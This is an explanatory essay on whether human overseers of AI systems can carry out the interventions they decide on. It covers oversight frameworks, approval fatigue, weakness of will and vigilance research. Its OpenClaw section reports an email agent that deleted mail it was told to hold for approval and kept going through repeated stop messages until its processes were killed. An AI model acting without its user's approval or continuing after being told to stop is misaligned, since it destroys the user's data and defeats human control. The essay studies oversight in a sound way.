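# Self-control in human oversight of AI: can overseers carry out the interventions they decide on?

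## What does self-control mean for a person who oversees an AI system?

An employee who watches a factory robot and can press a stop button when it is about to injure someone is carrying out human oversight. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, use the term for the supervision of a system by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence what the system does or what results from it. An admissions officer who can disregard an AI tool's assessment of an applicant is also an overseer, as is a programmer who sets an AI agent (a system that works through many steps of a task on its own) to edit files and must approve some of its actions before it takes them.

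The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, law enforcement and health care, as In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* explains. This oversight is meant to reduce the risks that remain after the developers have done their work. Those risks are hard to list in advance for agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents choose their own steps, so nobody can test every sequence of actions beforehand, and someone has to judge the actions while the agent is running.

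Oversight protects people only if the overseer is able to act. An employee overseeing a robot may see its arm swing towards a colleague, know that the stop button will halt it, and want to halt it. The employee still has to decide to press the button and then press it. Sterz and colleagues call the capacity to do both self-control.

### Approving actions and interrupting them

A factory could have the robot wait for the employee's approval before each movement, or let it run by itself while the employee watches and steps in if something looks wrong. Engineers and lawyers call the employee a *human in the loop* in the first case and a *human on the loop* in the second. The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg drew this distinction at a 2025 research seminar, reported in Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' *Challenges of Human Oversight*.

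The self-control an overseer needs depends largely on what happens when they do nothing. If an employee who is only watching the robot drifts off, the robot carries on, so the lapse of attention is directly dangerous. When the employee has to approve each movement, the robot stands still during such a lapse, and the danger is instead that the employee presses "approve" without looking. Mitchell and colleagues describe this happening to people who use AI agents and are also their overseers. The agent asks for permission so often that the user eventually stops examining the requests, which is known as approval fatigue.

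Writers disagree about whether approval counts as oversight. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) follows a classification by Kevin Baum and Johann Laux under which it does not. An approver is part of the process, since there is no output without their contribution, whereas an overseer stands outside the process and can correct it. On this view, a routine approval step provides no oversight. Much of the writing on AI agents uses "oversight" more loosely, as does Lauber-Rönsberg, who counts approval among the forms of human involvement. Even under the looser usage, a required click is poor evidence that anyone exercised judgement.

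Oversight also varies in timing. Faas and colleagues distinguish *synchronous* oversight, in which people watch a system as it runs and can intervene at once, from *asynchronous* oversight, in which they review its records periodically. They add *anticipatory* oversight, in which people set limits on what the system may do before it runs. In their own study of asynchronous oversight, eight tutors at a German university read anonymised conversations between students and an AI learning assistant, at least five a week each, and wrote feedback on the assistant's behaviour. The tutors needed to be able to keep reading carefully, week after week, through material they found repetitive, but they did not have to react within a second.

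With AI agents, one person may occupy several of these positions in an afternoon. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists some of them, including approving a plan, confirming a transaction, monitoring a stream of actions, intervening partway and inspecting the finished result. The positions differ in information, delay and workload. The survey also describes a limiting case in which an agent has already done something irreversible by the time it asks, so the person is notified but has no control.

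### The four conditions

Sterz and colleagues argue that if the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, an overseer is effective when they are in a position to reduce it, and that this is the case if and only if four conditions hold. The overseer has *causal power* when some action open to them would make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. They have *epistemic access* when they know enough about their situation, including what the risk is and what would avert it. They have *self-control* when they can decide on an action and carry it out. They have *fitting intentions* when they want to reduce the risk, as their role requires.

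The robot makes the differences fairly concrete. If the stop button is broken, the employee has no causal power, however alert they are. If they cannot tell a dangerous movement from a normal one, they lack epistemic access. An employee who sees the danger and does not care lacks fitting intentions. The authors treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and they leave words such as "sufficient" vague on purpose, because a robot that can crush a hand and a tool that ranks applications call for different amounts of knowledge and power. (The first three conditions together are also their account of when an overseer is morally responsible.)

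As defined here, an overseer has self-control if they "can decide for any path of action in their decision situation" and then carry out the one they choose. An overseer can therefore fail at either deciding or following through. This definition is wider than the everyday meaning of self-control, which is mostly resisting temptation. A footnote links it to what philosophers call guidance control, roughly the control that people have over what they themselves do.

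The definition describes a capacity, so an overseer can have self-control through a whole shift in which nothing goes wrong and they never intervene. It also covers *any* path of action in the situation. An overseer who has slipped into approving everything and could no longer bring themselves to refuse would seem to lack self-control, even when approving everything happens to be correct.

According to Sterz and colleagues, self-control requires overseers to be in their right state of mind and, in a relevant sense, free in their actions. They must also be able to keep their attention on the task and direct their actions purposefully. Attention matters because an overseer who is distracted when a decision is needed cannot make it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe oversight as a cycle in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide, and intervene.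 A radiologist, for instance, notices that an AI tool has marked a healthy region of a scan, judges that the error could harm the patient, decides to override the tool, and changes the report. Self-control as Sterz and colleagues define it matters both for the attention that monitoring requires and for the step from deciding to intervening.

Their examples of lost self-control are of two kinds. Severe sleep deprivation, intoxication and an active seizure are conditions of the person, and an employer could in principle check for some of them before a shift. The other example is someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where the work is so uneventful that a normal person "cannot help but let their mind wander". The same thing will happen to another healthy, rested, well-meaning person in that job. So self-control, as they use the term, belongs to a person in a particular job, and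 examining the person alone cannot establish it.

Acting quickly does not count against self-control. If the employee sees that the robot is milliseconds from injuring a worker and hits the stop button by reflex, Sterz and colleagues hold that the employee has still made a decision and carried it out, even without deliberating first.

### What supports self-control and what undermines it

A table in the same paper lists sixteen factors and marks which of the four conditions each one usually helps or hinders. Seven of the factors are marked for self-control.

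| Factor | Effect on self-control | Reasoning of Sterz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Supports | Overseers can learn to notice earlier that they are becoming inattentive |
| Conscientiousness | Supports | Self-disciplined people who make plans and keep to them are more likely to stay in control |
| Motivation | Supports | It leads people to start on a goal and persist with it |
| Adequate job design | Supports | Varied, significant work with some autonomy and feedback keeps people motivated, provided that it does not demand too much |
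| Accountability | Supports | People who expect to explain their conduct may try harder to meet the demands of the job |
| Exhaustion | Undermines | Tired and worn-out people may be bad at maintaining control |
| Automation bias | Undermines | After a long run without bad consequences, people may learn to be careless |

Automation bias is the use of a system's output as a substitute for seeking and weighing information oneself. Sterz and colleagues are unsure whether learned carelessness, in the later stages of this bias, is a problem of self-control or means that the overseer's intentions no longer fit the role, and they list it under both. They are also tentative about accountability. Expecting to have to explain their decisions might make overseers more attentive, but having to file a report after every override might lead them to leave a bad output alone.

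The self-control row has no mark for time pressure. The paper links time pressure only to epistemic access, because a few seconds may be too short to understand a warning, and to causal power, because an override option that exists for a split second may be gone before anyone can use it. This fits the paper's treatment of the reflex at the stop button. However, the paper does not argue that hurry leaves people's capacity to decide unaffected, so the blank cell should not be read as a finding that it does.

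The row is also blank for all five technical features in the table, such as intervention options and the system's understandability. Taken literally, that would mean a system's design has no effect on whether its overseer can stay attentive and act. A little evidence suggests otherwise. When Faas and colleagues gave their tutors a filter for choosing which conversations to review, the tutors could focus their effort and found the task more stimulating, and the paper containing the table gives dullness as its leading example of how overseers lose self-control. The tutor study was small and dealt with how the tutors experienced the work, so it doesn't show that they caught more errors.

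Sterz and colleagues built the table by reasoning from research in psychology and other fields, not by running an experiment, and they describe the paper as conceptual. They say that the list of factors is incomplete, that some marks depend on context, and that parts of the mapping need considerable empirical research. Every factor marked as affecting self-control is also marked as affecting epistemic access and fitting intentions. So if an experiment finds that exhausted overseers let more errors through, the table alone cannot show whether they failed to notice the errors, stopped caring about them, or noticed and cared but still did not act.

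### How others have used the framework

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be enabled, as appropriate to the circumstances, to disregard or reverse a system's output and to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure. Sterz and colleagues, who wrote with the Act in mind, read these provisions as requiring both causal power and self-control. A provider can secure causal power by installing the button, but it is much less obvious what it would install to secure self-control.

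In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, lists four necessary conditions for effective oversight. It credits them to Sterz and colleagues but replaces "self-control" with "agency", the ability to override the system's decision when appropriate. This shifts the emphasis from the overseer's state of mind to their standing in the organisation. The EDPS says operators lack agency when they fear the consequences for themselves of overriding a system that later proves right, or when they feel unqualified to challenge it.

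The EDPS discusses the overseer's psychological and cognitive state elsewhere in the document, where it addresses the mistaken assumption that operators are always able to do the task. It therefore covers in two places what Sterz and colleagues define as one condition. The EDPS's main example of missing agency also fits a different condition better. In 2020 Ofqual, the exam regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and its external advisory group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the group lacked causal power, so its members could not have changed the grades however resolute they were.

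The 2025 seminar where Lauber-Rönsberg spoke took place at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. The summary by Langer and colleagues names all four conditions, including self-control, and so does the working group that met to define human oversight. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because four of the group's six members had co-written the 2024 paper. Langer and Sterz, who were among the originators, did not list self-control separately in their own seminar talk, which gave three conditions and merged "control and power" into one.

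The framework that came out of the seminar no longer lists self-control as a separate item. Gaube and colleagues cite the 2024 paper, then ask whether overseers are able to act and whether the intervention is feasible, given its cost and the effort and time it takes. Being able to act, for them, includes authority, skill, willingness and an understanding of the situation. They place lapses of attention under monitoring, as one reason why people fail to detect a warning sign. Most of what Sterz and colleagues meant by self-control is still there, spread across three headings.

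Researchers who design interfaces for overseers have kept self-control as a condition, though its meaning has shifted somewhat. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as being in charge of one's own doing, for example by not being fatigued or drunk. This description covers the overseer's personal state but leaves out the dullness of the job. The study of the tutors a year later, which shares several authors with that paper, is closer to the original because it describes self-control as whether overseers can keep their attention on the task and act on what they see.

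## How does a failure of self-control differ from not knowing, not being able or not wanting to intervene?

Suppose a factory robot injures someone while an employee is watching it. The employee may have missed the danger, pressed a stop button that was broken, or not cared what happened. They may also have seen the danger, cared, had a working button and still not pressed it, in which case their self-control failed. These cases look alike from the outside because the robot carried on in all of them, but they need very different remedies. Neither a new button nor training in recognising dangerous movements would help an employee who saw the danger and froze.

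### An intervention as a chain

One way to separate the cases is to split an intervention into steps. The overseer notices something, judges what it means, decides what to do, begins to do it and completes it. In practice the steps can run together. An employee who hits the stop button by reflex goes through most of them in a fraction of a second. The steps correspond only roughly to the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues.

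| Step | What the employee does | Conditions it mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Sees the arm leave its usual path | Epistemic access, self-control |
| Judge | Realises that it will hit a colleague | Epistemic access |
| Decide | Settles on stopping the robot | Fitting intentions, self-control |
| Begin | Reaches for the button | Self-control |
| Complete | Presses it, and the robot halts | Self-control, causal power |

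The probability that the whole intervention succeeds is the product of the probabilities of the steps, each taken on the condition that the step before it succeeded:

P(success) = P(notice) × P(judge | notice) × P(decide | judge) × P(begin | decide) × P(complete | begin)

This example uses invented numbers and merges the five steps into three. Suppose an overseer notices 90% of dangerous actions, decides to intervene in 90% of the cases they notice, and completes 80% of the interventions they decide on. They then stop 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648 of the dangerous actions, or about 65%. More than a third get through, even though none of the three rates looks alarming alone.

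The formula works even if the steps aren't independent, because it uses conditional probabilities. These already account for the fact that someone who notices a danger late has less time to reach the button. But the result can be wrong if one of the probabilities was measured under different conditions. Suppose a researcher tells every participant that the robot is about to hit someone, and 95% of them press the button. That 95% can't just replace the 80% in the example, because the dangers that people notice unaided may be more blatant than average, or people may notice them with less time to spare.

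### What a catch rate leaves out

The easiest thing to measure in a study of oversight is the catch rate, the share of harmful actions that the overseer blocks. The overseer in the example has a catch rate of about 65%, the same as an overseer who notices only 65% of the harmful actions but blocks every one they notice.

These two people need different help. A stop button that never fails and takes no effort to press would raise the first overseer's catch rate from 65% to 81% but wouldn't change the second's. If they instead had an alarm that made every danger impossible to miss, the first overseer's rate would rise only to 72%, while the second would catch everything, assuming the second overseer still acted on every danger they noticed. Someone who knew only the two catch rates couldn't tell whether the button or the alarm would help more.

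A catch rate can also include successes that never went through the chain. A reviewer who rejects one request in five at random will block about 20% of the harmful ones without reading any of them. To detect this, an experiment has to include harmless actions and count how often people block them. These counts also help show how much evidence people want before they intervene. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which people gather evidence until they have enough to warrant intervening. Two overseers may see a problem equally well, but the one who wants more evidence before acting will have fewer catches and fewer false alarms.

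To find out which step failed, researchers would need a record of each one. If they planted errors in an AI agent's work and asked people to supervise it, they would have to log when each error became visible, whether the participant noticed it, whether they thought it harmful, whether they meant to stop the agent, when they first tried to, and whether the agent actually stopped. The computer records the last two. Eye-tracking can show that someone looked at an error, but not that they took it in. A key that marks an action as suspicious and does nothing else would give better evidence that participants noticed the error and judged it harmful. Pressing the key may make people feel committed to intervening, so some participants should not have it.

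The decision is the hardest step to observe. Researchers can ask participants afterwards what they had meant to do, but by then participants know the outcome and may adjust their memories to fit it. It is probably better to change one step at a time and measure the share of errors participants stop. Half of the participants could get an alarm for every error, and half of each group could get a one-key stop. If even participants with both stop few errors, the remaining failures occur between judging the error and beginning to intervene. Paying participants for each error they stop would then help to show whether they had lacked the will or the ability to intervene. The test isn't clean, because money could also help people who wanted to intervene but kept putting it off.

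### The OpenClaw incident

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, lost control of an agent that was going through her email. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source program that people connect to their accounts and direct by chat message. Yue had told it to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software compresses the older part of a conversation to make room for more, and her instruction was lost. Yue had planned to approve each deletion in advance, but without warning she was watching deletions that were already happening.

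Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts with a description of her screenshot, which gives the times. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent kept issuing commands to clear out old mail. She then ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. The agent didn't stop until she had killed all the processes there, according to her later message in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

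Accounts of the damage differ. The OECD's incident entry *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* reports hundreds of deleted emails, in a summary that the OECD labels as AI-generated. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only a reported attempt to delete them.

Yue had noticed the problem by 6:00 and was trying to stop it by 6:01. When the messages failed, she chose another method and ran to carry it out. She clearly decided on an intervention and followed through, so her self-control was intact. She seems instead to have lacked causal power while she had only her phone. Her chat messages seem to have been what Sterz and colleagues call a *pseudo-option*, an action that only appears to influence the system. Their examples are a malfunctioning stop button and a setting in which the overseer's actions don't count by default.

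OpenClaw's own code complicates that diagnosis. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a record of a change to the program, shows that the software previously aborted a task if the entire message was "/stop" or one of six single words, among them "stop", "abort" and "wait". None of Yue's four messages fits that rule. The change added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything" to the list. The notes for version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after Yue's post, also list the exact phrase "do not do that" (OpenClaw, 2026). All three of her orders became working stop commands, which suggests that the developers had seen her screenshot.

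So sending just the word "stop" from her phone might well have worked. Readers told her as much afterwards, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. If so, she had causal power all along but lacked epistemic access, which Sterz and colleagues take to include knowing what means of influencing the system exist. Some doubt remains because nobody has published which version she was running or how she had set it up. OpenClaw's help page *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* also gives a separate command for ending background processes that the agent has started, so an abort message might have left a deletion script running.

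Not knowing how to intervene and not being able to are harder to tell apart here than in theory. A stop command that works only in one exact wording is available in principle, but a frightened person is unlikely to guess it. According to the same help page, the software by default passes any other message that arrives during a task to the model as guidance at the next opportunity. Yue's orders probably reached the agent as more text to take into account and could not halt anything.

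Whichever of the two conditions was missing, a count of blocked deletions would have been the same if she had been asleep instead of trying for three minutes to intervene. This is a single case, reported by the victim herself, so it can't show how often overseers end up in this position. It does show that a failed intervention is not evidence of failed self-control.

The decision that Yue herself regretted came earlier. She had tried a safeguard only on a toy inbox, then trusted it on a full one, which she called a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). She misjudged the system, so this also belongs under epistemic access.

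### Does self-control require being able to do otherwise?

Yue had no trouble deciding. To say when an overseer does, we need to know what the ability to decide consists of, and the definition suggests two conflicting answers. Sterz and colleagues require that the overseer can decide for *any* path of action. But their footnote refers to guidance control, a term from *Responsibility and Control* (1998) by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who define it as a kind of control that a person can have without having any alternative.

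Fischer and Ravizza distinguish *guidance control* from *regulative control*. Suppose a learner driver turns right because she wants to. Her instructor has dual controls and would have forced the car right if she had tried to go left, but he never touches them. She has guidance control of the turn because it comes from her own way of making decisions, which is responsive to reasons. She lacks regulative control, which would also require the power to make the car go somewhere else. Fischer and Ravizza hold that moral responsibility requires guidance control, not regulative control. Their view builds on a 1969 argument by Harry Frankfurt, who described people who act entirely for their own reasons, while something that never intervenes would have prevented them from doing anything else. Frankfurt thought such people are responsible for what they do, but other philosophers dispute this.

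In one far-fetched case, a device in the employee's brain will make them decide to press the stop button if they are about to leave a dangerous robot running. The robot swings at a colleague, the employee presses the button of their own accord, and the device stays idle. The employee could not have decided otherwise, so they fail the "any path" requirement, yet the colleague is safe.

Suppose the device would instead block any decision to press the button. On a quiet afternoon, the employee sees that nothing is wrong and leaves the robot alone, and the device again does nothing. The employee has guidance control over leaving the robot alone, but is useless as a safeguard because they could not press the button even in an emergency.

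"Any path" is therefore too strong a requirement, and guidance control over what the overseer actually does is too weak. Sterz and colleagues give a better formulation when they apply their definition to oversight: *if* there is a course of action that would reduce the risk, the overseer can decide for it and then performs it. This requires the overseer to be able to act differently only when doing so would reduce the risk. Since the right course is sometimes to intervene and sometimes to leave the system alone, an overseer still needs to be capable of both over a working day.

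Guidance control is also undemanding because, for Fischer and Ravizza, it requires only moderate responsiveness to reasons. The person has to recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, but they need only be such that they would act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in *some* possible situation. Suppose a programmer approves everything an agent asks for and would refuse only if they saw it emptying their own bank account. That programmer may well have guidance control over each approval. This might be enough to hold them responsible for it, but it is far too little to protect other people from what the agent does.

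In another footnote, Sterz and colleagues concede that someone might see the reflex at the stop button as an instinctive jolt, though they see it as a decision. If it was only a jolt, the employee decided nothing, and so had no self-control and was not effective, despite saving a colleague from injury. Sterz and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds this unacceptable could change "can decide" to "could decide". That change would also require amending their claim that an effective overseer is simply a morally responsible one with fitting intentions, because a reflex might count as effective without being something the person is responsible for.

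They keep "can" to avoid discussing the idealisation that "could" brings in. This seems wise, because using "could" means specifying the circumstances, and a generous specification would count almost every overseer as able. For example, an overseer who has been awake for thirty hours could have decided properly if they had slept.

### Weakness of will and incapacity

People often fail to do what they are able to do. A programmer may know they should read an agent's request before approving it, and have time to read it, but click "approve" anyway because they want to go to lunch. Philosophers call this weakness of will, though they disagree about what it consists of.

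Alfred Mele, whose books on the subject include *Irrationality* (1987), treats *akrasia* as the central case of failed self-control. Akrasia is acting freely and intentionally against one's own better judgement. Self-control in his sense is roughly the opposite, the ability to master desires that conflict with that judgement. Richard Holton, in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), argues that weakness of will is giving up a resolution too readily, which he distinguishes from akrasia. He defines a resolution as an intention that a person forms to hold out against temptations they expect to feel later.

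The two accounts differ on cases that matter for oversight. The programmer who clicks while thinking "I shouldn't be doing this" is akratic, whether or not they had ever resolved to read the requests. Another programmer resolves in the morning to read every request, but by four o'clock has persuaded themselves that this agent is reliable and that skimming is sensible. When they click, they are acting on their judgement of the moment, so they are not akratic, but they are weak-willed by Holton's standard because they dropped their resolution for no good reason. Asking overseers whether they did what they thought best would reveal only the first programmer's lapse.

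On either account, weakness of will differs from incapacity in that the weak-willed person could have done better. No incentive would get someone having a seizure to press the stop button, but the hungry programmer would have read the request if a colleague had been standing behind them. Many cases fall in between, such as an overseer at the end of a double shift who might manage one more careful review with enormous effort, and no test clearly separates weakness of will from incapacity in all of them.

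Weakness of will has no obvious place among the four conditions. If self-control is a capacity, the hungry programmer has it but fails to use it. They also have causal power and epistemic access. Their intentions seem to qualify too, because Sterz and colleagues require only that an overseer *pro tanto* intend to reduce risks, which means intending it while giving other considerations suitable weight. The programmer would then meet all four conditions and still let the harmful action through. One could reply that skipping a check for lunch gives lunch too much weight, and Sterz and colleagues do count unwillingness to make the necessary effort as a failure of intentions. But that reply fits an overseer who doesn't care better than one who cares and gives in.

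The wording of the definition allows another solution. When Sterz and colleagues apply it to oversight, they write that overseers who decide on an action "actually perform" it. Read literally, this requires overseers to act as well as to be able to act, so anyone who decides to intervene and then doesn't has lacked self-control on that occasion, whether from weakness or from paralysis. This reading fits the purpose of the framework better, since risk falls only when someone acts. But it groups people who couldn't act with people who could have, and an employer would want to treat the two groups differently.

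### Where lapses of attention belong

Sterz and colleagues give a wandering mind as an example of lost self-control, although an overseer whose mind has wandered doesn't know what the system is doing. That sounds like a lack of epistemic access, and in the chain it is a failure to notice.

They can defend this because they don't treat the conditions as independent. They suggest that in many situations epistemic access and causal power may depend on self-control, but that self-control doesn't depend on them. For example, when an overseer's attention lapses, they stop knowing what the system is doing. The definition itself also supports this view. An overseer decides at the start of a shift to watch the system and has to keep watching it. An overseer who tries to do this and can't has failed to follow through on that decision, hours before any question of intervening comes up.

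The argument applies only to people who are trying to watch. Sterz and colleagues observe that when a system performs reliably, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. An employee who looks at the robot once a minute and answers email in between has chosen to do so, and may be in full control of themselves. They might have misjudged how often the robot fails, or they might not care enough. Another employee may be watching closely but lack information because the screen has frozen. All of these employees would miss the same swing of the robot's arm, and a log of missed errors wouldn't show why.

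Anyone using the chain can't measure self-control only by what happens after the overseer notices a problem, because part of self-control is already included in P(notice). An overseer who acts on every danger they see may still have poor self-control if boredom keeps them from seeing most dangers. Experiments on monitoring find that people get worse at detecting rare signals over a long watch.

### Capability and feasibility

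In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harms less likely and less severe, whereas Sterz and colleagues ask whether the overseer is in a position to reduce the risk. Gaube and colleagues then list preconditions for the two processes they consider fundamental.

Monitoring requires that the relevant information is available and that overseers detect it and interpret it correctly. For intervention, *oversight capability* means that the overseer is able to act, and *intervention feasibility* means that the action is workable. Capability includes the overseer's own authority, skill and willingness, as well as coordination with other overseers. Feasibility depends on the cost and effort of an intervention, how urgent it is, how often it is needed and what could go wrong.

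Their account includes deciding as a step but gives it no preconditions of its own. An overseer who decides to intervene and then hesitates would presumably count as lacking willingness, which the account explains in terms of tolerance for risk and a sense of responsibility. That explanation doesn't fit someone who is willing to intervene but can't bring themselves to act. "Capability" also covers so much that a finding of low capability would leave an employer unsure whether to grant more authority, provide training or hire someone else. The four conditions of 2024 are more useful for working out why a particular person didn't act.

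The newer framework, by Gaube and colleagues, handles the cost of intervening better. Sterz and colleagues count an unattractive option as a real one, so an employee who could halt an entire production line for fun has the power to do it. If stopping the line is ruinously expensive and the employee hesitates when the robot looks dangerous, they still have causal power on this view, and the failure must be one of self-control or intention. Gaube and colleagues can say that the intervention was barely feasible. This directs attention to the cost of stopping, which a designer can lower, rather than to the employee's character.

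They also allow for second attempts, because their process is a loop in which the overseer intervenes, observes the effect and adjusts. If the overseer in the invented example has time for another try with the same 80% chance of completing the intervention, that step succeeds 96% of the time, and the catch rate rises from about 65% to about 78%. This assumes that the two attempts are independent. When Yue typed one unrecognised phrase after another, the attempts all failed for the same reason, and switching to a different kind of intervention helped.

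Finally, Gaube and colleagues allow different people to carry out the steps. A radiologist who notices a run of bad outputs may have to report it to developers or compliance officers, who alone can retrain or suspend the system. When the team worked through a hiring system as a test case, they found that having two designated overseers created a risk that responsibility would diffuse between them. Both might be able to decide and follow through, yet each might leave it to the other. Sterz and colleagues define self-control for a single person, so both overseers could meet the condition while neither intervened.

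## Can people keep their attention on a system that rarely fails?

Overseers can act only on the dangers they notice, and when a system works well there are very few to notice. The armed forces had this problem with radar. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) recounts how, in 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar screens.

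Mackworth turned the job into a laboratory task. For two hours, people watched a pointer move round a plain dial in small jumps, about one per second. Roughly a dozen times each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer made a double jump, and they had to press a key. They caught about 84% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, about 74% in the second, and slightly fewer in each of the last two. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals the *vigilance decrement*. In later experiments, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

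Mackworth also found that a half-hour break, a phone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, according to *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate's (2025) review of 75 years of research. This suggests that the people watching were not simply unwilling to try, and it supports Sterz and colleagues' view that a dull job threatens self-control. Even after two hours, though, people still caught about seven double jumps in ten.

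### What exactly declines?

Suppose someone watches an AI agent and blocks any action that looks suspicious enough. Harmful actions look more suspicious on average, but some look less suspicious than some harmless ones. *Signal detection theory* describes this overseer with two numbers. *Sensitivity* (d′) is how much more suspicious the average harmful action looks than the average harmless one, measured in standard deviations. The *criterion* is how suspicious an action has to look before the overseer blocks it.

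Nobody can observe these impressions directly. But if both kinds of action follow normal curves with the same spread, researchers can work out the sensitivity from the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless actions that the overseer blocks:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The criterion is measured in standard deviations above the average harmless action. The numbers in this table are invented.

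| Overseer | True sensitivity | Criterion | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of the watch | 2.0 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| Later, if more cautious about intervening | 2.0 | 1.5 | 69% | 7% |
| Later, if worse at telling the actions apart | 1.5 | 1.0 | 69% | 16% |
| Later, if looking away a fifth of the time | 2.0 | 1.0 | 67% | 13% |

The catch rate falls by about the same amount in all three later cases, which is why *Beyond detection rate* (2025) objects to studying vigilance through detection rates alone. The last row is hard to interpret even with the false-alarm rate, because a person who looks away misses harmful and harmless actions alike. Putting 67% and 13% into the formula gives a sensitivity of about 1.6, although this overseer sees as well as ever whenever they are looking.

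Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether people become more cautious or less sensitive during a watch. That year Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory reported that people became more cautious, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that sensitivity fell. In 1979 Raja Parasuraman proposed a way to reconcile such results. In the studies he compared, sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In 1995 Judi See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority of the conditions, including many with slower tasks.

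David Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that some of this loss was an artefact. In many modern experiments people give almost no false alarms. If they become more cautious, their catch rate drops but their false-alarm rate can barely fall, so the calculated sensitivity drops too. To test this, Thomson's team asked people to respond whenever a word named a four-legged creature. One group also saw lures, which named creatures without four legs and so were easier to mistake for targets. Comparing responses to the targets and the lures showed that people had become more cautious over time but no less sensitive.

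Critics replied that Thomson's team had ignored large parts of the literature, and Klein and Feltmate agree. Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani (2021) used signals of varying strength to estimate lapses separately, and found lower sensitivity, more caution and more lapses. But when Rafael Román-Caballero and colleagues applied this method to a large existing dataset, lapses accounted for the apparent loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate conclude that lapses or scarce false alarms can make sensitivity seem to fall when it hasn't, though they don't think every measured loss should be dismissed. Studies have found growing caution more consistently than a loss of sensitivity.

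Some of that caution may be sensible. Angus Craig analysed 30 published studies and found support for the idea that people begin by expecting too many signals, then respond less often as they learn how rare the signals are. An overseer who has done the job for months would already have made this adjustment. If Craig is right, laboratory results may overestimate how much that overseer's performance declines during a shift and underestimate how cautious they are at the start.

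### Overload or boredom?

Buckley (2016) describes two competing theories of why attention lapses. On the overload theory, monitoring is hard work that uses up a limited mental resource. On the underload theory, monitoring demands so little that people respond mindlessly or start thinking about something else.

Breaks should help whether monitoring exhausts people or bores them, but for different reasons. If it exhausts them, a break should help to the extent that it lets them rest, and a second task should make their monitoring worse. If it bores them, almost any interruption should help, including one that takes effort. A modest second task might keep them alert, as long as they could still watch the system.

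Mackworth's phone call fits the boredom theory better, because answering the phone isn't much of a rest. Klein and Feltmate describe an early experiment that also fits it better, in which interruptions of only 30 seconds every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. Atsunori Ariga and Alejandro Lleras (2011) reported that two brief switches to a memory task prevented the decline, although William Helton and Paul Russell questioned this result the following year.

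Other evidence favours overload as an explanation. Mackworth's participants did worse overall while they were waiting for the call, which gave them a second thing to attend to. In a 40-minute simulated drive in a partly automated car, people missed more hazards when researchers made the monitoring more demanding, and they reported high workload and stress. Boredom alone doesn't easily explain this. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single theory will cover all the findings, and think that several causes often operate at once. An employer therefore can't assume that giving an overseer more to do will keep them attentive.

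### Automation complacency

Mackworth's participants had nothing else to look at, but most overseers do. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people in total. The participants flew a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions, steering and managing the fuel by hand. Meanwhile, an automated system monitored the gauges and corrected malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed.

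*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the first experiment. It had 24 participants, and 16 malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. In the constant-reliability group, the automation caught 14 malfunctions in every ten-minute period for half of the participants and 9 for the other half. In the variable-reliability group, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one period to the next. When the automation missed a malfunction, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the wandering pointer and press a key.

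People caught an average of 82% of the malfunctions the automation missed when its reliability varied, but only 33% when it was constant. The gap was significant from the second ten-minute block onwards. The researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, and the constant-reliability group improved but didn't catch up. The two groups did equally well at steering and managing fuel, so watching the automation more closely didn't measurably worsen performance on those tasks.

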